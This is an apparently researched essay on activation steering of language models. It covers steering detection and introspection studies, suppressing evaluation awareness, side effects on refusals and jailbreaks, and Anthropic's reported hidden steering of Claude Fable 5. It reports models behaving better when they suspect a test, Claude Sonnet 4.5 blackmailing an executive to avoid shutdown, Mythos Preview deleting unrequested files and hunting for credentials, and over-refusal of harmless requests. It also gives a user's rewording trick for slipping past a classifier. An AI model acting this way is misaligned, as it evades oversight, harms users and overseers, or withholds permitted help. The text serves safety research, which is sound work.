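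| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five models became easier to steer, partly because strong steering had often made the original models write nonsense, which did not count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, while the trained version gave fluent but wrong answers. The training also raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with when it was not being steered from 1% to 23%, and lowered Gemma's score on a school maths test from 82.8% to 13.0%.

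When Gemma is steered with different concepts, the resulting changes to its activations turn towards one shared direction in the later layers, and the model had learned to report this direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found no sign that the model then uses this signal to cancel the steering. They suggest that teaching a model to resist steering would need a separate training objective, such as rewarding correct answers given under steering.

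The models trained to detect steering also tend to miss vectors unlike those they were trained on. Gemma reported 91% of vectors taken from a logistic-regression probe, which were similar to its training vectors. It reported only 1% of vectors of the same length from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, because these pointed in quite different directions from the training vectors. A developer could therefore steer such a model unnoticed by building the vector another way, provided the new vector still had the desired effect.

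Gemma's detection rate rose with injection strength, as the formula suggests, from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. But the rise is too steep for the simple bell-curve model. A single linear score that matched the last two figures would catch about 29% of injections at a strength of 0.5 and raise false alarms in about 11% of unsteered cases. The trained Gemma did neither, so it had probably learned something more complicated than a single linear score.

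### Noticing an injection but misnaming it

Some open models can report injections without this training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported 53.9% of injections and Llama reported 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. They reported none in 80 trials without an injection.

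Both models were much worse at identifying what the thought was about. Neither named the right concept in more than about 14% of trials at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the vector represented. Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

Lederman and Mahowald suspected that even when a model named the injected concept correctly, this had little to do with detecting the injection. A vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", so a model that has already said yes may reach the right word because it is still being steered. When they stopped steering Qwen before it began to answer, it reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept far less when the injections were at later layers. With injections at layer 35, Qwen also took longer to name the right concept,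 about 43 words on average, than to guess "apple", which it usually did after about 12.

vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, who summarise their 2026 paper on latent introspection in a LessWrong post, found that some information about the concept does survive. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first turn of a conversation. In the second turn, with the steering off, they gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and read its leaning towards each number from a late layer. This recovered 43% of the information needed to identify the concept. A model may therefore hold information about how someone steered it that its own free answer does not contain.

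### How much of the effect is a tendency to say yes

*Introspection or entropy?*, a 2026 post that tested 14 open models, offers a simpler explanation for many of the yes answers. It argues that injection makes a model less confident in general. Models normally give a confident no when asked if they detect an injected thought, so anything that weakens their confidence moves the answer towards yes.

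*Introspection or entropy?* also argues that controls like Lindsey's can miss this effect because they count answers. Suppose a model's log-odds of saying yes are −2 for the question about injected thoughts and −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", and that steering raises both by 3. The chance of a yes rises from 12% to 73% for the first question, but only from almost zero to about 0.1% for the second, which an experimenter would record as no change.

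When the post compared log-odds directly, the average shift was nearly the same for detection questions and factual ones, but in some models the detection question shifted much more and in others much less. A model's confidence beforehand predicted much of the shift, and in several models, answers that should obviously be yes moved towards no. The models were also no more likely to report a thought about oceans when the injected vector was for "oceans" than when it was for an unrelated word.

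*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) similarly found that a general shift towards yes explained the whole effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but noted that larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may be different. Lederman and Mahowald also saw this bias in a large model, Qwen. At one setting, it said yes 29% of the time when asked if it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to either of these.

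In the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*, vgel objected that the experiment there kept steering the model while it answered, which adds noise to the answer. The experiment by vgel and colleagues stops steering earlier, so the model can draw only on what remains from the first turn. When the prompt included a document explaining how a language model might introspect, steering raised the probability of a yes to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Without such help, steering raised the probability by less than one percentage point.

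Asking a model to locate an injected vector, instead of asking yes or no, avoids much of the problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) labelled ten positions in a prompt and injected a vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the position's label or answer "none", and only its first token counted. Gemma-3-12B found the position 66% of the time, Qwen3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 44%, compared with 10% for guessing. A general loss of confidence might make a model pick some position, but it wouldn't help the model pick the right one.

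These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The false alarm rate also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models respond to something but doubt that it is the injection itself. The injection was the only unusual event in Lindsey's trials, so a model that only registered something odd would have scored just as well. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they pushed the model towards a concept with text in the prompt, without intervening on its activations. Four open models often called this an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

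Singh and colleagues take this to mean that the experiments have not shown that models monitor their own states. Even a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large could be accurate without any self-monitoring. The distinction matters less for a safety test, because a model that only detects that something is odd could still behave more carefully when someone steers it. However, it would also do so after many strange prompts.

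### Why so few signals reach the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma3-27B produces its reports. They used transcoders, tools that break the work of an MLP layer into many separate features. The mechanism they describe has two stages:

1. Just after the injection, a very large number of features each respond weakly to a push in some particular direction. Macar and colleagues call these evidence carriers.
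2. Evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers. When nothing unusual happens, the gates make the model answer no.

When Macar and colleagues reset the 200 strongest gate features to their values from an unsteered run, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also found evidence against a simple bias toward answering yes. If a vector caused a yes only because it pointed along a "yes" direction, the opposite vector should cause a no. Among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, steering along the difference between their vectors triggered a report in both directions 23.3% of the time.

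Zou and colleagues describe a similar division of roles, but in different parts of the network. Groups of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. Macar and colleagues found that attention mattered little and that one MLP layer mattered most. The difference in tasks may explain part of the difference in findings, since naming a position requires the model to carry information from one token to another, which attention does.

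Training after the initial text-prediction stage strongly affects these reports. Before that training, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, false positives disappeared only after direct preference optimization (DPO). This training also seems to suppress accurate reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single learned vector to another part of the model raised detection by about 75 percentage points without false positives.

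vgel and colleagues saw a related pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The signal grew through the late layers, where under the best conditions it was almost perfectly accurate, then fell sharply in the last two. They don't know why. Low reporting rates in today's models are therefore weak evidence that the models lack the information, and a change in training could raise the rates without anyone intending it.

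A model may also fail to mention a steered state that affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states representing pain, which changed what a model did and remained readable at the point where it formed its answer. After training, the model could name these states without error. Without that training, no method of asking produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

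### Steering away the suspicion of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. To see how a model behaves without this awareness, developers can build a steering vector from prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest real use, then use it to steer the model away from recognising a test. If the model then behaves worse, it may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

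According to Mishra and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but its unsafe behaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed its evaluation awareness, reaching 8% in one trial with one particular vector. They cite the system card for the earlier Claude 4 models as the source of these figures, so the exact number warrants some caution.

Such a test works only if the model doesn't notice the steering and take it as a sign that researchers are at work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs when it suspects nothing, and always behaves well when it notices steering. If it notices in a share q of runs, the test measures a rate of

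30% × (1 − q)

Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to recognise an injection without an explanation 4% of the time. At that rate (q = 4%), the test measures 28.8%. If the model being tested noticed as often as the best model that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained, the test would measure about 1.4%, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the model behaves well even when it suspects nothing.

The model would also have to infer from what it noticed that it was being tested, and then change its behaviour despite the steering. Either step could fail, because a vector that weakens the idea of being tested may also weaken that inference, and the models trained to detect steering were worse at resisting it. But those models had to resist a push towards a specific wrong answer. To look safe, a model would only have to behave well for the rest of the conversation, which may be easier.

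A stronger vector may suppress suspicion more completely, but it is also easier to detect, because the SNR grows in proportion to the steering strength α. Developers could check whether the model detects the steering by asking it about injections in separate runs with the same vector, although it may detect more when asked directly than it would notice by itself. Repeating the test with unrelated vectors of the same length would also help show whether strong disturbances in general make the model less safe.

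Even if a model doesn't notice that it is being steered, steering may produce behaviour that would never occur in real use. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to resist attacks on its activations. Forcing replies to begin with "Here" made the ordinary version comply with 92.8% of harmful requests, but it never worked on the version with extra training. Steering, however, made that version comply with 91% of the harmful requests. A failure under steering shows that the behaviour is possible, but not that a user could trigger it or that it would occur in deployment.

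Later studies suggest that evaluation awareness is hard to isolate. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) distinguishes two thoughts that Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning: that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it had the first thought. Inserting such thoughts into its reasoning shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases, so they helped cause the difference. A steering vector could therefore halve how often a model mentions a test without changing its suspicion that it is in a safety test.

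Counting how often a model mentions being tested is also a poor way to check that the steering has worked. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models they studied, but the models' answers rarely mentioned being tested, and the probes' scores barely predicted which answers would. In the models they steered, steering towards the idea of a test made these mentions more common, but steering away from it did not reliably reduce them because there were almost none to begin with.

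The same problem affects a reassuring result from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Suppressing evaluation awareness did not raise the self-preservation scores of either model tested, which is some evidence that they had not been hiding such a bias. But one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, used words suggesting awareness in only 0.8% of its unsteered answers, so there may have been little to suppress. Steering it towards suspicion lowered its score from 56.7% to 39.9%, which suggests that it would behave differently if it suspected a test.

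A plain sentence in the prompt can sometimes work better than a steering vector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model whose output contains a marker that depends on how much the prompt looks like an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset, and steering vectors were less effective. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a model that is already in use. A prompt also leaves no injected vector for the model to detect, though the model may not believe the statement if it has good reason to doubt it.

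Outside researchers can try such prompts on any model, but steering requires access to the activations. In the self-preservation study, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed signs of evaluation awareness in 42.6% of its answers and scored low on self-preservation, at 12.7%. The study did not establish whether the model has little self-preservation bias or was hiding it during the test. According to the study, steering evidence would be needed to decide.

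## Arguments for and against steering deployed models

Steering a deployed model changes the answers that users rely on for as long as the steering vector stays in place, whereas steering a model during a safety test changes only what the company's researchers see. Anthropic announced one use of steering in the deployed Claude Fable 5 and dropped it within 48 hours, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Most of the evidence on whether companies should steer deployed models comes from researchers' tests of open models.

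### The case for steering

Steering is easy to try and to undo. If a vector turns out to do harm, the company can stop adding it, which restores exactly the original model.

Supporters also point out that if a company adds a steering vector only after training, no training update has rewarded the model for counteracting it. If training on hard coding tasks has rewarded some cheating, for example, the company could turn up a vector for honesty, or turn down one for concealment, and perhaps recover a better-behaved version of the same model.

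This holds only while the steered model's output stays out of later training, since a successor trained on it could pick up whatever habits produced good answers despite the vector. Choosing the vector is also a form of selection. A developer who tries 200 vectors and keeps the one that most lowers a misconduct detector's score is optimising against that detector, and may end up with a vector that changes the score more than the model's conduct.

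The benefits of steering are clearest for needless refusals. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026), Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods for reducing these refusals on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. With the mean-difference method, the share of such requests that Llama 3.2 3B answered rose from 68% to about 100%, and Gemma 2 2B's rose from 63% to 81%. Scores on tests of general knowledge and maths mostly changed little. The main exception was a method that learns the steering vector by direct optimization, which cut Qwen 2.5 7B's knowledge score from 62% to 33%.

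Developers may not need elaborate tools to find parts of a model they can steer with. Researchers often look for directions with sparse autoencoders, which someone has to train for each model. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's individual MLP neurons are just as sparse a set of building blocks. *Contrastive Neuron Attribution*, a method from Nous Research, steers through such neurons. It compares activations on prompts that elicit a behaviour with those on prompts that elicit the opposite, then switches off the 0.1% of MLP neurons that differ most. A published summary reports that this removes the behaviour without lowering benchmark scores, and that it still works at strengths where adding a vector to the residual stream starts to degrade the model.

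A company could often get a result similar to steering by adding a sentence to the system prompt. A commenter on the post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which adding vectors worked no better than a carefully written prompt. A prompt is also easier to inspect. But users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions, whereas a vector stays in place whatever they write.

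### Limiting drift along the Assistant Axis

Steering every reply by the same amount is crude if the problem arises only in some conversations. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more selective method for models that slip out of their usual character.

Three open models answered the same 240 questions as themselves and as 275 characters, including consultants, bards and ghosts. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation on its ordinary answers minus its average activation when playing the characters. Requests for practical help kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis. Emotional conversations and conversations that pressed a model about its own nature tended to move it away from that end. Harmful or bizarre replies sometimes followed.

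The remedy, activation capping, sets a floor τ for how far an activation must lie towards the Assistant end. If v is the axis scaled to length one, then

h′ = h + max(0, τ − v·h) v

With a floor of 2, steering adds 1.5 to an activation's component along the axis if that component is 0.5, and adds nothing if it is 3.

Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts designed to draw a model into a harmful character, and it did not reduce overall performance on four tests of ability. It also helped in simulated conversations with vulnerable users. Without capping, Llama 3.3 70B eventually claimed a special bond with a distressed user and endorsed their wish to withdraw from the world. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with capping, the model identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

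None of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model, and Lu and colleagues describe using such methods in a product as an open challenge. The floor that worked best was close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers, so capping probably changes many replies that had not drifted.

The choice of floor is a bigger problem outside English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis separately in 31 languages from one of the same models, Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two separate English extractions. English was the only language in which the model's average default state was above a floor calibrated in English. A company that used that floor everywhere would shift the model's default state in the other 30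 languages, most of all in those with little text on the web.

That might help, since models tend to be less safe in those languages. When Yoo and colleagues pushed the model towards the Assistant end in nine languages, the share of persona-based jailbreaks that got clear, useful help with something harmful fell from 51.1% to 22.9%. At high strengths, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. But the finding about the floor comes from measurements of activations, and we can't tell from those how an English floor would change ordinary answers in Swahili. A company would have to test that before offering the capped model to Swahili speakers.

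### Weaker refusals from harmless vectors

Steering can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the vector has nothing to do with safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) took the role of a developer who wants a more useful product. They built one vector to make models comply more readily with harmless requests and another to make them write in JSON, a standard data format. They then gave three open models 400 undisguised harmful requests.

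The compliance vector raised the share of these requests that Llama 3 8B answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was much smaller, because the unsteered model had refused only 2% of harmless prompts. The JSON vector, which is meant only to control formatting, raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%. The ICML conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning can also reduce refusals.

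Goyal and Daumé tried to prevent this by building their vectors partly from examples of a model refusing harmful requests. The protection mostly worked on plainly worded requests, but it failed when they put such requests inside known jailbreak prompts. The figures below are for the mean-difference method.

| Model | Plain harmful requests handled safely, before and after steering | Harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts handled safely, before and after steering |
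|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all four models with all five methods. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the models' activations. A jailbreak prompt moves the activations for a harmful request closer to those for harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer the disguised harmful one. A developer who tested only requests without jailbreaks would have concluded that the steering was safe.

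*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for many traits in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The effect was hard to predict from the trait's meaning. For example, a vector for hostility to LGBTQ people made models harder to jailbreak.

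The angle between the vector and the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, predicted the effect on jailbreaks better. In every model but the smallest of the six, this angle accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how strongly different vectors affected jailbreaks. A developer can remove the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction, much as concept ablation removes a direction from activations. Li and colleagues found that this consistently reduced the vectors' influence on jailbreaks. It can't be a complete remedy, though, because vectors that barely overlap with the refusal direction also weaken refusals. When researchers added random vectors to open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model.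 In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction, so overlap with the refusal direction probably doesn't explain most of these cases. A vector that got one harmful request through usually failed on others, so developers cannot list the dangerous vectors in advance.

Fine-tuning, which companies do routinely, can have the same side effect. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. The models in these experiments were small and ran without the separate misuse classifiers used with products like Claude, which would stop some of the harmful replies. Steering can also strengthen a model's defences. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that steering improved robustness to a jailbreak prompt, but warns that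 reversing the sign of the steering direction may make a model less safe.

Xiong and colleagues had some success with steering vectors built from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts. They recommend that developers treat a vector like a software patch by attacking the steered model themselves before release and repeating those attacks whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

Those tests should include the company's own probes. Steering at the layer that a linear probe reads shifts all its scores by the same amount, so the probe may miss attacks until the company resets its threshold. Steering at an earlier layer can shift the scores by different amounts for different texts, and a new threshold may not be enough to correct for that.

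### Calm models and destructive actions

A steering vector's name may give little idea of how it will change a model's behaviour. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic describes investigating why the model sometimes took destructive actions while coding. For example, it had deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete and changed a live database when asked about a fault.

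Anthropic's researchers cut off transcripts just before a destructive action and steered the model as it continued from there. Vectors for peaceful and relaxed states made destructive actions more common, while vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as caution and perfectionism made them less common. Steering towards positive emotions made the model less likely to stop and think before acting, which seems to explain the difference, since stopping to think made the risks more salient to it. Even without steering, positive-emotion vectors were more active than usual just before destructive actions. The researchers used an earlier version of the model, in which this misconduct was more pronounced than in the released version.

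Results from another Claude model suggest the opposite. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible had a compromising secret. It chose blackmail in 22% of cases, and steering it towards calm lowered that rate. A company that knew only this result might have steered its coding agent towards calm and ended up with more deleted files. The two experiments used different vectors, models and tasks, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

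Changing the strength of steering can also reverse its effect. In one session, Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When the researchers amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less because it refused to continue more often. In some other settings, moderate steering of this kind made misconduct more common, while stronger steering made it rarer. Anthropic suspects that such features represent both the forbidden act and its wrongness, and that the wrongness begins to dominate as the steering gets stronger.

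Choosing features by their descriptions is also unreliable. A study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt.

Experiments revealed all of these surprises, so a company could choose its vectors by their measured effects instead of their names, but it would have to know which effects to measure. Anthropic tested whether a relaxation vector led to deleted files because file deletion was already a known problem. Few developers would think to run that test on a vector they had chosen to give a customer-service model a gentler tone.

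### Resistance and the usable range of strengths

Steering also has to keep working, and some models partly recover from it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. When asked about probability, Llama 3.3 70B began to write about body positions, stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake, and restarted with a better answer while the steering continued. It recovered like this in 3.8% of about 4,900 responses, compared with less than 1% for each of four smaller models. Without steering, the researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials.

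The model need not have detected the steering to restart its answer. When the researchers had the unsteered model continue off-topic openings written under steering, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering, so the text alone can trigger a restart. It is harder to explain why the model stayed more on topic after restarting. Its steered text scored 54.5 for relevance on average after a restart, but its steered continuation scored 30.4 when the researchers instead supplied an on-topic opening of the same length.

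McKenzie and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the model's size from the effects of its architecture or training. They counted only corrections that the models stated outright, and they leave open whether models would resist steering towards honesty or other safety-relevant aims. But Llama 3.3 was not trained to correct itself, let alone to resist a steering vector. Training may therefore produce some resistance without selecting for it, because noticing and correcting mistakes is useful in ordinary work and may also help a model resist steering.

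Prompts can strengthen a model's resistance to steering. Telling the model to get back on track if it went off-topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. A user could write the same instruction, so a company should not assume that users can't affect its steering. The instruction might also help protect a model against an intruder who had gained access to its activations, because the model can't tell harmful steering from beneficial steering.

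Steering is useful only if some strength changes the model's behaviour without ruining its answers. In 2024 Anthropic found a range of such strengths in Claude 3 Sonnet. All 29 features it tested shared this range, and steering within it barely changed scores on a general knowledge test. In Anthropic's later experiments on Mythos Preview, the limit for one set of vectors was about a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, above which strange outputs were no longer negligible.

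*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the range of usable steering strengths will disappear as models improve. Its author had Claude run an informal test on Google's Gemma 3 models. Claude asked them what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while a vector made from the words "owl" and "hawk" pushed them towards "owl". Small models gave the wrong answer at strengths that still let them solve simple coding problems. As the strength increased, the largest models became incoherent before they said "owl". The range also narrowed with size on two further questions, which the author tried only on the three smaller models.

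Critics replied that the test used the simplest form of steering on very few questions, and one strongly recommended intervening at more layers. The same critic reported no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters with a different technique based on the model's weights. Larger models may also store well-known facts more redundantly, which would make a false answer about a bird harder to induce than a change of tone. The author accepted that false facts are probably a hard case, but was more worried by the trend across model sizes. The author added that steering is a poor basis for safety if it works only as long as researchers keep finding better methods.

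McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of Llama 2 models in which steering vectors became less effective as the models grew. Li and colleagues found that steering changed the success rate of jailbreaks more in larger Qwen models. If both trends hold generally, steering larger models will have less of the intended effect and a greater unwanted effect on jailbreaks, but the studies used different models and vectors.

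Researchers usually limit steering strength to the point where the model's text or test scores start to get worse. Goyal and Daumé's steered models mostly kept their scores but lost up to half of their resistance to jailbreaks. Some steering strengths that seem to leave a model unharmed may therefore be unsafe.

### Covering a fault or repairing it

Suppose a company finds that its coding agent cheats, and steering it with an honesty vector makes the cheating rarer. The vector leaves the weights that produce the cheating unchanged, so the cheating will return if a customer later runs the model without the vector or an engineer leaves it out of a software update. Fixing the problem in training would avoid this weakness.

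A company can sometimes repair a fault by removing the training data that caused it, which also stops the data from affecting later models. Anthropic traced some of Mythos Preview's misconduct to training data that had rewarded closely related behaviour, in some cases just by searching the data for key phrases. But it also found that many of the model's destructive tendencies were present before the later stages of training, which slightly reduced them, and its researchers struggled to link changes in behaviour to particular internal representations. For faults like these, a company may have no obvious data to remove.

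Users need protection while developers look for the cause of a fault. Steering has one clear advantage over training against a detector, because the company can switch off the steering vector at any time and study the fault, whereas training may only hide it.

The underlying fault still has to be repaired, however, and steering can make that less likely to happen. Users encounter only the steered version, so if steering makes a fault ten times rarer, the company will receive about a tenth as many examples of it from them. Managers also have less reason to pay for a difficult repair once the complaints have stopped. Evaluating the model both with and without steering, as Xiong and colleagues advise, would keep the fault on record. A company could also set a date for removing the steering vector, which would give its developers a deadline for the repair.

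### Consent and welfare

Steering can wrong a model only if models have experiences or interests, and nobody knows whether they do. Anthropic writes in the Mythos Preview system card that it remains deeply uncertain about this but is increasingly concerned. In automated interviews, the model's answers consistently expressed negative feelings about having no input into its own training and deployment, and about possible changes to its values and behaviour. Its answers also raised the concern that its training might have made such reports invalid.

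One reader of *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compared steering to drugs. A person may welcome a drug that improves concentration, and a model might similarly accept some steering vectors, but drugging someone without consent is different. The reader's example was Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 public demonstration in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model often tried to change the subject and sometimes briefly succeeded, but at other times it seemed delighted to talk about the bridge.

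The post's author rejected the comparison because no drug makes a person believe a particular false name or bring rabbits into every conversation. The author would steer models if safety required it, and make amends later if people decided that the models had been harmed. The reader agreed that high enough stakes would justify steering without consent, but feared that inconsiderate uses could damage a cooperative relationship between models and developers that alignment training may need.

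A model's consent to being steered would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic measured a Claude model's preferences among 64 activities and found that steering the model with an emotion vector while it read an option changed how much it preferred that option. A steered model's approval of its own steering is therefore weak evidence. Developers could ask the unsteered model instead, but training shaped that model's preferences too.

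Training changes a model's preferences far more deeply than a removable vector does, and developers do not ask the model's permission for that either. Anyone who accepts training therefore needs another reason to object to steering. One possible reason is that steering may work against a model's tendencies in every reply instead of changing them as training does, as Golden Gate Claude's attempts to change the subject suggest. It is also uncertain whether this is unpleasant for the model.

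In the experiments, steering Mythos Preview towards frustration or paranoia reduced its destructive actions. A company could therefore make its agent safer by holding it in a state that would be miserable if the model feels anything at all. Vectors for caution and careful thinking also reduced destructive actions, and they raise less concern about the model's welfare, so a company would have good reason to try them first.

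### Why research and training are different

Most of these objections are weaker when developers steer a model in research or training, because they can measure the effects before anyone relies on the model. Anthropic suppressed three vectors related to awareness of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview, to see how the model behaved when it was less aware. It used random vectors as a control and kept the steering strength low enough to avoid odd outputs. Misconduct rose moderately, mostly as cooperation with users' misuse, but stayed below the rates for unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

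If one of those vectors had weakened the model's refusals for some unrelated reason, the measurement would have been misleading. That matters because companies rely on such tests when they decide what to release. But no user would have received a harmful answer, and the researchers could have repeated the experiment with different controls. The welfare objection still applies, since a model that can suffer could presumably suffer in a laboratory.

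With preventative steering, developers stop adding the vector before release, so testers can examine the same model that users will get. If the method has left a hidden problem in the weights, testers have a chance to find it.

If a company adds one vector at the same layer and strength for every user, the result is in effect a new version of the model, which the company can test like any other. Testing becomes impractical if the steering changes with the user or the request. Ten vectors with five possible strengths each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million, and vectors applied together can interfere with one another.

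Outside researchers depend on the company deploying a model to tell them when it is steered. If the company steers only some conversations and does not say which, a researcher may test the unsteered model and publish results that do not apply to the steered version that other users receive.

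## Hidden steering in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would weaken its newest public model in certain conversations without telling the users, and that steering vectors were one of its methods. It dropped the plan within about 48 hours.

### What Anthropic announced

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted organisations, while Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to the public with extra safeguards. Anthropic's launch post described three of these safeguards, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request on one of these subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

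The launch post did not mention a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card. It covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Users would not see this safeguard. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

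Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads, and steering changes its activations. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often additional ones that a company can switch on for selected requests. Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended loss of skill, according to the part of the card that Mowshowitz quotes.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher within those organisations. Assuming nearly all the affected requests came from them, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of the answers they received if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they were heavy users and sent 1%.

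### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic limited the model because of the pace of AI development. Its revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the company worries about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms do little to stop the developers most willing to break them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later clarified that its main targets were foreign adversaries.

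Anthropic hid the limit to make it harder to evade. It explained afterwards that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Mowshowitz compares a visible block to an oracle, because people can use it to learn exactly which requests the classifier catches and reword a request until it gets through. The company then has to compensate by blocking a much wider range of requests. One user wrote that Fable helped with interpretability research as long as they said "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". Mowshowitz presumed that such users were mostly joking, but people with worse intentions could use the same approach.

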